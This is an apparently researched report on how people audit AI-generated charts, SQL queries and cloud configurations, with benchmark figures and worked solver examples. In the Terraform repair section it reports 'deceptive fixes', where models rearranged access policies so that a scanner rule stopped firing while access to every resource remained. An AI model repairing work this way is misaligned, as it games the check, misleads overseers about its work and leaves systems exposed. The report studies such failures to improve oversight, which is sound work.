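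The gains from structured critique depended on how closely the figure resembled a reference figure under free-form critique. For GPT-5.4-mini, structured critique added 8.5 points to figures with resemblance scores between 20 and 40, took 3.2 points from those between 40 and 60, and made almost no difference above 60. In one successful case, the critique identified that the values in a stacked bar chart didn't match the data, although the chart's form was right. In an unsuccessful case, a minor concern about the styling of a sunburst chart, a kind of layered pie chart, led to a failed repair.

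Yang examined 17 cases in which the structured critique had made things worse. In 13, the main cause was an unnecessary or badly executed edit. In three, the model had misjudged the figure, and in one the request was ambiguous. The cases were selected, so the proportions may not hold generally, but they suggest that better vision alone would not prevent most of these failures.

To keep the structured critique from spoiling easy cases, Yang let the system leave a draft unchanged and tested this with GPT-5.4-mini on 30 selected cases. Scores rose from 76.3 to 79.1 on easy cases that the critique had previously spoiled, but fell from 74.8 to 63.4 on hard cases that it had previously rescued, and the overall average went down. The system had accepted some drafts that looked plausible but were seriously wrong.

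*ChartJudgeBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests 26 models as judges and also finds that their main failure is accepting plausible but flawed charts. In one task, the judge must decide whether an edited chart follows the instruction and leaves everything else unchanged. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 were both right 79.1% of the time. Gemini accepted 95.1% of the good edits but 36% of the bad ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 64% of the bad ones. Majority voting over repeated judgements helped some of the stronger models but did not reliably correct the leniency.

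In another task, the judge must choose the better of two charts, one of which has a deliberate flaw. Wu and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and gave credit only if the judge chose correctly both times, so random guessing would score about 25%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 95.0%, GPT-5.2 79.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 53.6%. Gemini 3 Pro had also written the flawed versions, which may have raised its score. Several open-weight models scored far below 25% because they nearly always chose the same position; DeepSeek-VL picked the first chart 99.9% of the time. If each pair is shown in only one order, this bias can be mistaken for a preference between the charts themselves.

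These judges were lenient, whereas the models in VisAudit kept changing charts that were already correct. Differences between the tasks could explain this, since VisAudit's models had editing tools and instructions to review a chart, while the judges only had to approve or reject a finished one. A model's error rate in one role is therefore a poor guide to its error rate in the other.

Edited code can run and draw a chart even when the requested change is missing or wrong, so the result also needs to be judged. *VisEditBench* (2026) describes this as a recurring failure. For example, labels still overlap or an arrow points to the wrong data point.

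### How far the scores apply to current models

Newer models have replaced most of those in these studies. ARC Prize's *Results*, a dated table of models' scores on reasoning puzzles, lists Claude Haiku 5.5 in October 2026, and versions of Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 in November. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Sinnona and colleagues tested, are several generations old. ChartJudgeBench's leading models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and the three models in Yang's study are also out of date, and Claude Fable 5, the joint leader on bluffbench2, has a successor.

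VisAudit, the most recent of the large tests, appeared in October 2026, when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was current. But Liu and colleagues mostly chose small or inexpensive models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had already been superseded, so their 47.4% is not an upper limit for the strongest models. Scores on bluffbench rose from 9% to 73% in 15 months, and the best current models would probably beat many of the scores above.

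It is harder to predict how much they would improve on each kind of error. Better vision should help with misread axes and overlooked outliers, but most of the damage in Yang's cases came from editing charts that needed little or no change. An organisation can measure both kinds of error in the model it plans to use by planting known faults in some of its own charts, leaving others untouched, and counting missed faults and false alarms separately.

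## Database queries: comparing the query or comparing the answer

In *text-to-SQL*, a model turns a question in ordinary language into a database query. The database runs it, and the person who asked sees a table or, often, a single number. A wrong number usually looks as plausible as the right one, so someone has to check the query, the answer or both.

Text-to-SQL benchmarks pair each question with a *reference query* written by a person. They usually measure *execution accuracy*. A program runs the model's query P and the reference query Q on one test database D, and marks P as correct if P(D) and Q(D) match. On BIRD, a widely used benchmark, two results match if they contain the same rows, ignoring repeats. BIRD's test would therefore accept either of the earlier queries for buyers with a closed sale, although one lists some buyers three times and would inflate a count.

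### How comparing answers goes wrong

Two different queries can return the same answer by chance. Suppose a model leaves `status = 'closed'` out of the query that counts home sales. If every sale in the test database is closed, the counts are the same and the query passes. *Taming SQL Complexity* (Zeng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example of a query that should select employees who earn more than 50,000 but has no salary condition. Sparse test data make such matches more likely, because many unrelated queries return the same empty result.

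Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, measured this on Spider, another benchmark. They made small changes to reference queries, such as dropping a condition or reversing a comparison. They kept the 832 altered queries that gave a different result on at least one database in a *test suite*, a set of generated databases with the same tables and columns. On the benchmark's own database, 7% of these still gave the same result as the original query. The errors were artificial, so the rate for errors made by real models may differ.

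Execution accuracy can also reject an adequate query. Zeng and colleagues list harmless differences such as column order, column names, and row order when the question doesn't ask for one. BIRD's comparison ignores row order but not extra columns. If the question is "Which year had the most sales?" and the reference returns only the year, a query that also returns the number of sales fails.

For business use, Zeng and colleagues propose a looser standard, *weak equivalence*. Two queries are weakly equivalent if they will most likely return the same results on the database in practical use, or if trivial edits would make them equivalent. This standard suits a tool for quick questions, where rejecting a useful query may be worse than accepting a slightly flawed one. It is riskier for a query that will run every month on new data, because a missing condition may later change the results.

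### Searching for a database that separates two queries

SpotIt takes the opposite approach and makes the test stricter. Instead of relying on one test database, it searches for a database on which the two queries disagree. Since no algorithm can decide equivalence for all queries, it checks *bounded equivalence*. Two queries are equivalent up to a bound K if

Q₁(D) = Q₂(D) for every permitted database D with at most K rows in each table

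A permitted database is one that follows the schema, which lists the tables, their columns and rules such as which values must be unique.

SpotIt doesn't try these databases one at a time. It describes the problem to an *SMT solver*, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. Klopfenstein and colleagues illustrate this with two queries on a table R:

```sql
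-- Q1
SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 1;
-- Q2
SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 2;
```

With K = 1, the table has a single row. Let x be the whole number in its `id` column, a the value that Q1 returns, and b the value that Q2 returns. The constraints are:

- If x > 1, Q1 returns one row with a = x. If x ≤ 1, it returns nothing.
- If x > 2, Q2 returns one row with b = x. If x ≤ 2, it returns nothing.
- The two results are different.

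When x is 1 or less, both queries return nothing, and when x is 3 or more, both return x. Only x = 2 satisfies all the constraints, because Q1 then returns 2 and Q2 returns nothing. A table with one row whose `id` is 2 is therefore a *counterexample* to the claim that the queries are equivalent. If no value had satisfied the constraints, the solver would have proved the queries equivalent on every table with at most one row.

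In the main experiments, SpotIt began with one row per table and went up to five. When the solver found a counterexample, SpotIt ran both queries on it in a real database engine, because the constraints do not capture every detail of SQL. These runs confirmed between 93% and 96% of the counterexamples. Finding a counterexample took less than four seconds on average. A variant of the method also tried each counterexample on other systems' queries for the same question.

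A small bound can miss a difference. For example, if one query lists buyers with more than five purchases and another lists those with more than six, both return nothing on a purchases table with at most five rows. Such misses seem uncommon on BIRD, where raising the bound above three revealed few further differences.

SpotIt also lets a query pass if the solver runs out of time or the query uses a part of SQL that the tool doesn't support. On BIRD, SpotIt could not encode about 3% to 6% of the query pairs. On the harder Spider 2.0 benchmark, it could not encode 39% of the pairs for one system and 49% for another. An auditor should therefore record "equivalent up to five rows" and "not checked" as separate results.

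Some counterexamples are also unrealistic. Liu and colleagues had an AI reviewer label 521 answers that passed on Spider's own databases but failed on the test suite. In 16% of cases, the reviewer judged that the queries differed only on values a real database would not contain. According to *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026), a later version of SpotIt lets users add constraints on the data, which can rule out such cases.

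### What the stricter test did to the scores

Klopfenstein and colleagues obtained queries from ten text-to-SQL systems for 1,533 BIRD questions. They ran SpotIt on the queries that had passed the ordinary test. These are the six systems with the highest execution accuracy, with SpotIt's scores including the shared counterexamples:

| System | Execution accuracy | Rank | Accuracy with SpotIt | Rank | Drop in points |
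|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-32B | 71.3% | 1 | 57.8% | 4 | 13.5 |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.5% | 2 | 59.1% | 1 | 11.4 |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.4% | 3 | 55.0% | 6 | 14.3 |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.2% | 4 | 59.0% | 2 | 10.2 |
| CSC-7B | 69.2% | 5 | 58.0% | 3 | 11.2 |
| RSL-SQL | 67.7% | 6 | 55.8% | 5 | 11.9 |

The other four systems kept their ranks. Klopfenstein and colleagues report that scores across all ten systems fell by 11.3% to 14.2%. These figures are percentage points, and the range calculated from the individual scores is slightly wider, at 10.2 to 14.3 points. Each system lost between 15% and 21% of its original score.

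### When the reference query is wrong

SpotIt shows that two queries differ but not which of them is wrong, so the differences that the ordinary test missed are not necessarily all errors by the models.

One BIRD question asks for the date of birth of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The database records normal levels as `-` or `+-`, so the query should exclude both. The reference query instead contains this condition:

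```sql
WHERE T2.rnp != '-' OR '+-'
```

The database engine treats the text `'+-'` on its own as false, so the reference query's condition excludes only `-`. A model's query correctly excluded both values. On BIRD's test database, both queries return 1989-08-28. SpotIt found a database with one patient, whose level was `+-`, for which the reference query returns the patient's date of birth and the model's query returns nothing. The stricter test marked down all ten systems because their queries were not equivalent to this incorrect reference.

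In another case, the question is ambiguous. It asks how many male patients diagnosed with Behcet disease and tested between 1995 and 1997 did not stay in hospital. One query counts examinations and the other counts distinct patients. Both return 2 on the test database, but their results would differ if one of these patients had two examinations. Klopfenstein and colleagues accept both readings, since someone might want to know the hospital's workload or the number of people treated.

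In a random sample of 50 of CSC-32B's counterexamples, the main problem was the model's query in 26% of cases and an ambiguous question in 10%. The reference query was at fault in more than half. SpotIt had rejected 207 of CSC-32B's queries that passed the ordinary test. If the sample is representative, only about 54 of these were the model's errors, which would account for 3.5 of the 13.5 points the model lost. This estimate is rough because the sample is small.

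Agreement among systems can help locate faulty reference queries. On 36 questions, all ten systems passed the ordinary test, but SpotIt found that none of their queries was equivalent to the reference. Manual inspection found a problem with the reference in 31 cases, an ambiguous question in three and an error by the models in two.

Two larger audits confirm that faulty references are common. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, used an AI agent to find suspicious examples and had human SQL experts decide each case. They found errors in 52.8% of a 498-example subset of BIRD, and in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0 examples with public reference queries. These figures include ambiguous questions and mistakes in the background information supplied with a question. One question asks about enrolment in grades 1 through 12,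 but its reference query uses a column that also includes kindergarten.

Jin and colleagues then corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD examples and retested 16 systems. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to first. Klopfenstein and colleagues had used the uncorrected references and ranked a version of CHESS ninth out of ten, both by execution accuracy and with SpotIt. Correcting the references therefore changed CHESS's rank far more than SpotIt's stricter comparison did.

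The second audit, which Liu and colleagues published in September 2026, covers all 508 questions in Spider-Realistic, a set of reworded Spider questions about 19 databases. An AI reviewer first looked at answers that the test suite had rejected and flagged 73 questions whose reference it suspected. Two SQL experts, who did not see these flags, then judged 153 reference queries:

| Group of questions | Questions in group | References judged | Defective |
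|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the AI reviewer | 73 | 73 | 40 |
| Reviewed but not flagged | 130 | 40 | 8 |
| No answers rejected by the test suite | 305 | 40 | 3 |

Weighting each group by its size gives an estimate for the whole set:

(73 × 0.548 + 130 × 0.200 + 305 × 0.075) / 508 = 17.5%

The 95% interval runs from 12.2% to 22.8%. The experts worked in the same laboratory as the research team, which is a weakness. The estimate is not directly comparable with the figures from Jin and colleagues, because the benchmarks differ and the experts counted ambiguous questions separately. Some defects were simple. One reference query searched for a student named `timmothy`, but the database stores the name as `Timmothy`, so it returned nothing.

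Liu and colleagues also had two other experts judge the answers from two text-to-SQL systems without seeing the references. For the two systems, the experts judged 18% and 15% of the answers that the test suite accepted to be wrong, but only 37% and 36% of those it rejected. Where both experts agreed, the single database matched their verdict on 79% and 80% of answers, slightly more than the 77% and 74% for the stricter test suite. Both tests treat the reference as correct, so checking against more databases cannot fix a faulty reference.

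This also affects systems that decline to answer when they are unsure. Liu and colleagues had each system write 50 queries per question and answer only if enough of them gave the same result. They set the threshold so that no more than 10% of questions should receive a wrong answer. The systems met this target when judged by Spider's own databases, but the experts put the true error rates at 20.0% and 17.2%.

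### Auditing without a reference query

An organisation that uses text-to-SQL for new questions has no reference queries, so it has to look for faults in other ways. Some faults can be found without knowing the question. Shen, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors*, classified thousands of wrong queries by hand and found that about 26% of the errors were of this kind. For example, a query might look for the status `legal` in a column whose only values are `Legal`, `Banned` and `Restricted`. Another might sort lap speeds stored as text, which ranks 91.610 above 257.320 because 9 comes after 2. BIRD's reference query for one question contains the same sorting mistake.

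The queries came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old, so the proportion may not apply to current models. Errors that depend on the question are harder to find. For example, if the question is how many molecules have a triple bond, a query that counts bonds instead of molecules still runs normally and returns a plausible number.

*SQLENS* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that combines *error signals*, which are warnings that part of a query may be wrong. Some signals, such as a join that uses more tables than necessary, come from the query and the database. Others come from the result or from a language model that compares the query with the question.

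One of their examples asks how many women opened accounts at the Jesenik branch. The generated query returns 0, but the correct answer is 26. The query has three faults:

1. It looks for `jesenik` in lower case, which matches nothing.
2. It looks for the gender `Female`, but the database uses `F`.
3. It matches client numbers with account numbers, although they identify different things.

The zero is a useful warning, but correcting only the first two faults gives 23, which looks reasonable. An auditor who stopped there would miss the third fault. SQLens can still find it from the query and schema, because the client and account tables have no valid direct link. It also reports that the query doesn't need the account table.

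Individual signals are unreliable, so SQLens estimates how far to trust each one from its agreement with the others, without needing known answers. The results below are for queries from two systems, DIN-SQL and CHESS, on BIRD. All figures are percentages:

| Signal | DIN-SQL precision | DIN-SQL recall | CHESS precision | CHESS recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal result | 99.7 | 37.0 | 98.5 | 13.3 |
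| Condition that matches nothing | 96.1 | 46.8 | 81.3 | 10.6 |
| More tables than necessary | 73.9 | 15.6 | 55.1 | 8.8 |
| Language model's self-check | 86.7 | 43.0 | 50.3 | 15.7 |
| All signals combined | 81.6 | 76.4 | 52.5 | 44.7 |

An abnormal result almost always indicates a real error, but most errors don't produce one. The signals also worked less well on CHESS, the more accurate system, probably because fewer of its errors were obvious. About 32% of CHESS's queries were wrong. At the rates in the table, SQLens would flag about 143 of the 320 wrong queries in a batch of 1,000, along with about 129 correct ones.

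Gong and colleagues used BIRD's reference queries to decide which queries were wrong, so faults in those references make these scores less reliable. If SQLens accepts a correct query that disagrees with a faulty reference, the score counts this as a missed error. All the queries they tested and the language-model signals came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since replaced.

As with charts, automatic repair can break queries that were correct. Shen and colleagues tested several repair methods on a set of queries that included 690 wrong ones. A model given every query, with its result and the permitted values, repaired 161 but broke 53 correct ones. When asked to rewrite only queries that failed to run, returned nothing or contained missing values, it repaired 75 and broke four. An overseer who cannot review every change should prefer the narrower method.

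Other recent work compares the query with the question. *PV-SQL* (2026) uses fixed patterns to extract requirements from the question, then parses the query to check that it contains the necessary constructs. This can find a missing count or sort, but a construct can be present and still be wrong, as in the query that counts bonds instead of molecules.

Arif and Singh (2026), in *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems*, designed a checker for companies that cannot give the evaluator access to their databases. A language model reads the question, the text-to-SQL system's rewording of it, and the query. It awards up to five points for the query's filters and up to five for its overall meaning. The score out of 100 is

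score = (filter points + meaning points) / 10 × 100 × confidence factor

where the confidence factor is 1, 0.8 or 0.5, depending on how sure the model says it is.

Without the database, this method can miss faults obvious from the result. The instructions tell the model to assume that all table and column names exist and to ignore differences in capitalization in filter values. The lower-case `jesenik` would therefore count as correct, and so could `Female`. A query that returns 0 instead of 26 could get full marks for its filters. Arif and Singh report average scores between 82.1 and 91.3 for three production systems, but not how often a high score meant a correct answer.

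An auditor could also have two models write a query for the same question and use SpotIt's search to compare the queries. The auditor could then turn a counterexample into a question for the user, such as "Should a patient with two examinations count once or twice?" This would reveal ambiguities without a reference query, but it would miss a mistake that both models made.

Where many questions use the same business terms, an organisation can write a few trusted definitions instead of a reference query for every question. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* proposes checking queries against approved definitions that a computer can run. One definition of a closed home sale could then help check every query that counts such sales. But a mistake in the definition would affect all those checks, so it needs more careful review than a single reference query. The organisation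 also has to record when each version applies. If the definition was expanded in 2016 to include sales filed as "completed", a comparison with 2015 could show growth that came only from the new definition.

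## Cloud configurations and access policies: checking before deployment

An overseer can render a chart before inspecting it, because a wrong chart does no harm until someone believes it. But deploying a cloud configuration can itself do harm. If the configuration makes a bucket of clients' records public, strangers can copy the files as soon as they are uploaded. Anyone who inspects the running system after that will find the exposure too late to prevent it.

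*Infrastructure as code* is the practice of declaring servers, storage, networks and permissions in text files and letting a tool create them. The most widely used tool is HashiCorp's Terraform. Its `validate` command checks that the files are well formed, `plan` lists what Terraform would create, change or delete, and `apply` carries out the plan. An auditor can therefore inspect both the files and the plan before Terraform changes anything. The plan fills in many values that are calculated or taken from outside the files, but some, such as addresses that the cloud provider assigns, remain unknown until `apply`.

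### One scanner rule, step by step

A *scanner* is a linter for configuration files that looks for known security faults. Checkov, an open-source scanner, has a rule called CKV_AWS_8, which requires encrypted disks on servers in Amazon's cloud, AWS. Chauhan (2026), in *IaC-Guard-V*, uses a server template much like this one, which breaks the rule:

```hcl
resource "aws_launch_configuration" "lc" {
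  image_id                    = "ami-example"
  instance_type               = "t2.micro"
  associate_public_ip_address = true
}
```

In outline, the check works as follows:

1. Checkov parses the file and finds each block that declares a server template.
2. Inside the block, it looks for a `root_block_device` section, which describes the server's main disk.
3. If that section contains `encrypted = true`, the disk passes. Here the section is missing, so Checkov reports the rule's name and the lines of the block.

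The fault is something missing from the file, so the rule's author had to know what AWS does by default. An AWS administrator can also turn on disk encryption for a whole account. Because that setting is in the environment rather than the file, the rule would raise an alarm even though the disk would be encrypted.

### Valid files and secure files

*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, August 2026) presents a benchmark in which seven models wrote Terraform for 17 tasks involving storage buckets, encryption keys and private networks. Each model attempted each task five times with each of six prompts, producing 510 files. Some prompts did not mention security, others gave general advice, and the most detailed named the scanners' checks and the settings they require.

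The team ran Checkov and another scanner, Trivy, on every file that passed `validate`. A file passed Checkov only if it broke none of the rules for AWS. It passed Trivy if it had no finding of medium severity or higher. In these results for five of the models, the first column covers all prompts and the other two cover only the most detailed ones:

| Model | Valid files | Valid files that passed Checkov | Valid files that passed Trivy |
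|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 80.4% | 23.1% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 1.9% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 1.4% | 16.4% |
| WizardCoder-33B | 77.8% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 48.8% | 0% | 7.3% |

The other two models, CodeLlama-13B and Magicoder-7B, produced too few valid files for a useful comparison. The team calls one model Claude Opus 4 but accessed it under the identifier for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones tested here.

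WizardCoder's files were valid almost as often as Claude's, but none of them passed Checkov with any prompt. An organisation that accepts a file because `validate` succeeds therefore learns almost nothing about its security. Valid files can also fail at `plan`, as 27% of GPT-5.4's did. Across all the models, the usual cause of `plan` failures was a variable with no value.

Claude's high scores depended on the prompt. When the prompt did not mention security, none of its files passed Checkov and only four passed Trivy. The detailed prompts listed the checks that the scanners would run, so the 92.5% measures how well the model follows such a list, not how secure the result is when someone simply asks for a bucket. More detail did not always help. GPT-5.4 passed Trivy 51 times with general advice and 24 times with the detailed prompts, which led it to attempt more complicated designs.

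### What a pass means when scanners disagree

With the detailed prompts, Claude produced 134 valid files. Of these, 31 passed both scanners, 93 passed only Trivy and 10 passed neither. No file from any model passed only Checkov.

These results don't show that Trivy overlooked 93 dangerous files. Vargas and colleagues report that the most common Checkov failure was a bucket that sends no notification when its contents change (583 findings), followed by a bucket with no copy in a second region (534) and a network with no traffic log (229). A missing notification doesn't expose any data, and an agency might reasonably decide not to pay for a second copy of its sales figures. The team also applied a severity threshold to Trivy but not to Checkov, so part of the gap comes from its scoring method.

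A pass means only that a file broke no rule above a particular severity on a particular list. An organisation should decide which rules matter for its own systems, block files that break them, and record the scanner, version and threshold behind each pass. Two scanners cover more faults than one, but both may pass a storage bucket that is private when the organisation meant it to be public.

### How people's files score

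A model's score is hard to interpret without a human score to compare it with. Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, ran the scanners Checkov, Trivy and KICS on 634 configuration files written by people and 1,196 written by models. The human files came from three public repositories, and the rest were written by nine models, run in 12 setups, for 100 scenarios.

The main measure is the number of findings per resource, where a resource is a single declared item such as a bucket or server. The human-written files averaged 2.66, with a median of 1, so a rule that blocks every file with any finding would block at least half of them.

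Small files have more findings per resource, so Shaw compared files of similar size. The models' rates were between 3.2 and 3.9 times the human rate. The ratio was highest for files with one resource, at 4.9, and fell to 1.4 for files with 20 or more, where the difference was not statistically significant.

These ratios probably overstate how much less secure a model's file would be than a human's for the same job. By Shaw's classification, 52 of the 100 prompts asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open remote-login port, so a model that did as asked got a finding. Without those prompts, every configuration's rate is still at least 2.4 times the human rate. But the human authors were working on different tasks, and many of their files are teaching examples.

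The study's method of counting resources may also exaggerate the gap. In the models' files for CloudFormation, Amazon's own configuration format, Shaw's program counted an average of only 0.9 resources per file, and Shaw warns that this inflates the rate. Undercounted files end up among the smallest, where the gap looks widest. The study is good evidence that scanners flag models' files more often than people's, but weaker evidence for any particular ratio.

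Chauhan discovered the prompts that asked for insecure settings by auditing the published data. Shaw's first version had wrongly described the prompts as specifying only what the system should do. Rerunning the analysis would not have revealed this error, because the numbers were correct.

### Repairs that satisfy the scanner

If a file fails, an organisation can ask a model to repair it. Chauhan tested this on 50 faulty Terraform files from Checkov's test collection. A repair counted as verified if the new file could be parsed, no longer triggered the target rule and triggered no new ones. In the first condition, the model was not told which rule the file broke. In the second, it was told the rule. In the third, it was also shown the results of a failed attempt and could try again up to twice.

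| Model | Rule not named | Rule named | Rule named, with retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 34% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 32% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 42% | 70% |

Given the server template with the unencrypted disk, Sonnet turned off the server's public address but left the disk unencrypted. A reviewer might well approve that change as a security improvement. When given Checkov's output, the model added the missing encryption setting.

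Surprisingly, naming the rule lowered the success rate. Chauhan suggests that it made models focus on the resource in the report and miss others with the same fault in the same file. On 20 files for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, both Claude models succeeded every time, with or without retries. Those files are usually simpler and describe a single item.

Checkov supplied both the feedback and the final verdict, so the 92% measures how often Opus could satisfy Checkov. It would include any repair that stopped a rule from firing without removing the danger. Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026), in *TerraProbe*, looked for such repairs by adding further layers of checking. These are their results for 96 repairs by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite:

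| Check | Repairs that passed |
|---|---|
| The reported finding is gone | 83.3% |
| The whole file passes Checkov | 10.4% |
| `validate` succeeds | 90.6% |
| `plan` succeeds | 39.6% |
| The plans before and after the repair can be compared | 38.5% |

The 10.4% looks worse than it is, because the prompt told the model to leave unrelated parts of the file alone, including any other faults. Many plans failed because the test environment lacked something the file needed. When the team supplied substitutes, the number of real-world files with comparable plans rose from 14 to 45 out of 68.

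Human reviewers then examined the 37 repairs whose plans could be compared without substitutes. All 23 repairs to files with deliberately inserted faults were genuine. Of the 14 repairs to real-world files, ten removed the finding but left the danger in place. In nine of these, the model had rearranged an access policy so that the rule no longer matched it, but the policy still gave access to every resource. The paper calls these *deceptive fixes* based on their result. It has no evidence that the model meant to mislead anyone. GPT-4o produced nine such repairs out of 14, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced eight out of 14.

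However, they may be less common than this, for two reasons. First, reviewers found none among the 31 further repairs that became comparable with the substitutes, so the rate across both groups is ten in 45, or 22%. Second, Alsaid and colleagues describe CKV2_AWS_11, the rule in the nine cases, as a ban on access to every resource, but Vargas and colleagues list the same identifier as the check for network traffic logs. If the second description is right, those cases need to be examined again. TerraProbe's layers of checking are therefore more useful than its failure rate.

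### Faults that return during repeated repair

Retries can also undo earlier work. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) followed 5,968 attempts at writing Terraform, each with up to five rounds of repair by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Mistral Large. They compared each version with the one before it, whereas earlier studies had reported the best score so far after each round, which can never go down.

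In 13.8% of attempts, at least one check that had passed later failed. Under a stricter count, the figure is 3.3%. In the paper's example, a repair leaves one of two encrypted buckets unencrypted. This is a lost check under the first count but not under the stricter one, because the check still passes for the other bucket.

Agyekum and Santos prefer the strict figure and attribute most of the difference to ambiguity in files with several resources. But in their own example, a bucket did lose its encryption. The inclusive count can also be wrong, for instance when a repair adds an unencrypted bucket without changing the existing ones. The true rate probably lies between the two figures, and recording results for each resource separately would determine it.

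When a repair step caused a previously passing check to fail, the model had usually added, removed or renamed whole blocks instead of editing a setting. These steps changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for other repair steps. About 37% of these checks passed again in a later round.

The average share of checks passed rose from 73.2% before any repair to 83.1% after three rounds, then barely changed. The paper recommends stopping at three. That limit is sensible, but files that passed every check dropped out, so the averages cover a different group of files as the rounds go on. It is safer to save every version, compare the results for each resource after each round, and reject any round in which a check the organisation cares about stops passing.

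### Turning a policy into logic

A rule that looks for a pattern in the text can miss the same permission written in another way. *Policy analysis* avoids this by working out which requests a policy allows. An access policy consists of rules that allow or deny requests, and a request states who wants to do what to which resource. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, set out the translation for AWS policies:

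allowed = (some allow rule matches) ∧ ¬(some deny rule matches)

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". A request that matches no rule is denied. Zelkova, Amazon's analyser for AWS policies, translates each policy into logic this way and passes the result to an SMT solver, the kind of program SpotIt uses to compare database queries.

Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, follows the same principles. Suppose an AI system writes these two rules for the home-sales bucket:

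```
permit (principal, action == Action::"read", resource)
when { principal.isStaff };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"read", resource)
when { principal.isContractor && resource.isConfidential };
```

The agency's requirement is that only the records team may read confidential files. Write *staff*, *contractor* and *records* for facts about the person, and *confidential* for a fact about the file. Then:

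- allowed = staff ∧ ¬(contractor ∧ confidential)
- breach = confidential ∧ ¬records

The solver looks for a request that makes both lines true. For a breach, the file must be confidential and the person must be outside the records team. The `permit` rule requires the person to be staff, and the `forbid` rule blocks contractors from confidential files. A permanent employee in the marketing department, for example, meets all these conditions, so the solver returns that employee's request as a counterexample. A tester who tried only a contractor and a member of the public would have seen both refused and might have approved the policy.

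Changing the condition of the `forbid` rule to `resource.isConfidential && !principal.isRecords` gives:

allowed = staff ∧ ¬(confidential ∧ ¬records)

This contradicts the definition of a breach, so the solver reports that no request satisfies both. The proof covers every possible person and file, whereas SpotIt could rule out differences only on databases up to a chosen size.

Such a definite answer is possible because Cedar is a restricted language. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024, *Cedar*) designed it so that its translation into logic is sound and complete and the solver can, in principle, always reach an answer. Translating and solving took 75 milliseconds on average for the policies in their example applications.

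The same method can compare two versions of a policy, which is useful after an AI system has edited one. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, a to-do application lets users create lists and view their own, but a separate rule stops interns from creating any. Someone merges the two rules. The solver finds a case where an intern could view his own lists under the old version but not the new one, because the merged rule accidentally stops interns from viewing lists as well as creating them.

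Asking a language model what a policy allows is much less reliable. Vatsa and colleagues gave models AWS policies and 20 requests for each, half of which the policy allowed. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, predicted between 59% and 68% of the decisions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The models tested, which included Grok 3, are now old, but a solver answers such questions exactly and with little computation, so there is little reason to rely on a model for them.

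To use a solver, however, an administrator must ask a precise question, and may not know what to ask. PolicySummarizer, a tool from the same study, describes everything that a policy allows. It derives an exact pattern for the names of the accessible resources and has a language model write a simpler version. It counts how many names the two patterns share and discards the simpler one if the overlap is below a threshold that the user sets. In a user study, accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change rose from 39% to 93% with the tool. The simpler patterns can still differ slightly from the policy, so the exact pattern is the better choice for anyone who needs certainty.

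### Who checks the requirement

The corrected home-sales policy lets a contractor on the records team read confidential files, which the original policy forbade. The agency's requirement doesn't specify whether this is acceptable. The solver can't determine this either, because it only compares the policy with the requirement it is given.

*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works out the requirement before writing the policy. A language model breaks a document into small conditions and writes each in Cedar, and a reviewer approves them one at a time. A program uses the approved conditions to calculate a *floor*, the requests that the policy must allow, and a *ceiling*, the limit on what it may allow. A model then writes the policy, and the solver returns a counterexample whenever the policy denies a request in the floor or allows one beyond the ceiling.

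In their example, a musician shares an unreleased album. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. When the team deleted the embargo rule from a finished policy, the solver found that the producer could download an embargoed track.

The solver cannot catch a misunderstanding in the conditions. "Band member" could mean a member of this album's band, or anyone whose account has the role "band member". Under the second reading, members of any band could download the album, and a policy that allowed this would pass every later check. Only a reviewer who knows what the musician meant can reject that reading.

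To measure how often such mistakes occur, the team tested AutoCedar on 200 requirements with known correct policies. AutoCedar completed 197 policies, and all of them passed the checks it had derived from the requirements. But only 178 allowed exactly the same requests as the correct policy. In each of the other 19, the floor or ceiling was wrong. In 17 of those, the floor included requests that the correct policy denies, so the solver required the generated policy to allow them.

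The method was still much better than asking the same model to write the policy directly, which produced 132 correct policies. But the study did not test human review, so it shows where the remaining errors are but not whether reviewers would catch them. The requirements were also clearer than most real ones, because a model had written them from structured descriptions.

### When the deployed system departs from its file

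Checks before deployment cover only the system described in the configuration file. The running system can later come to differ from that file, which is called *drift*. Suppose a Terraform file defines the home-sales bucket as private and passes every scan. An administrator then makes the bucket public by hand so that a colleague can fetch a document, and forgets to reverse the change. The file still passes because it hasn't changed, but the records are public.

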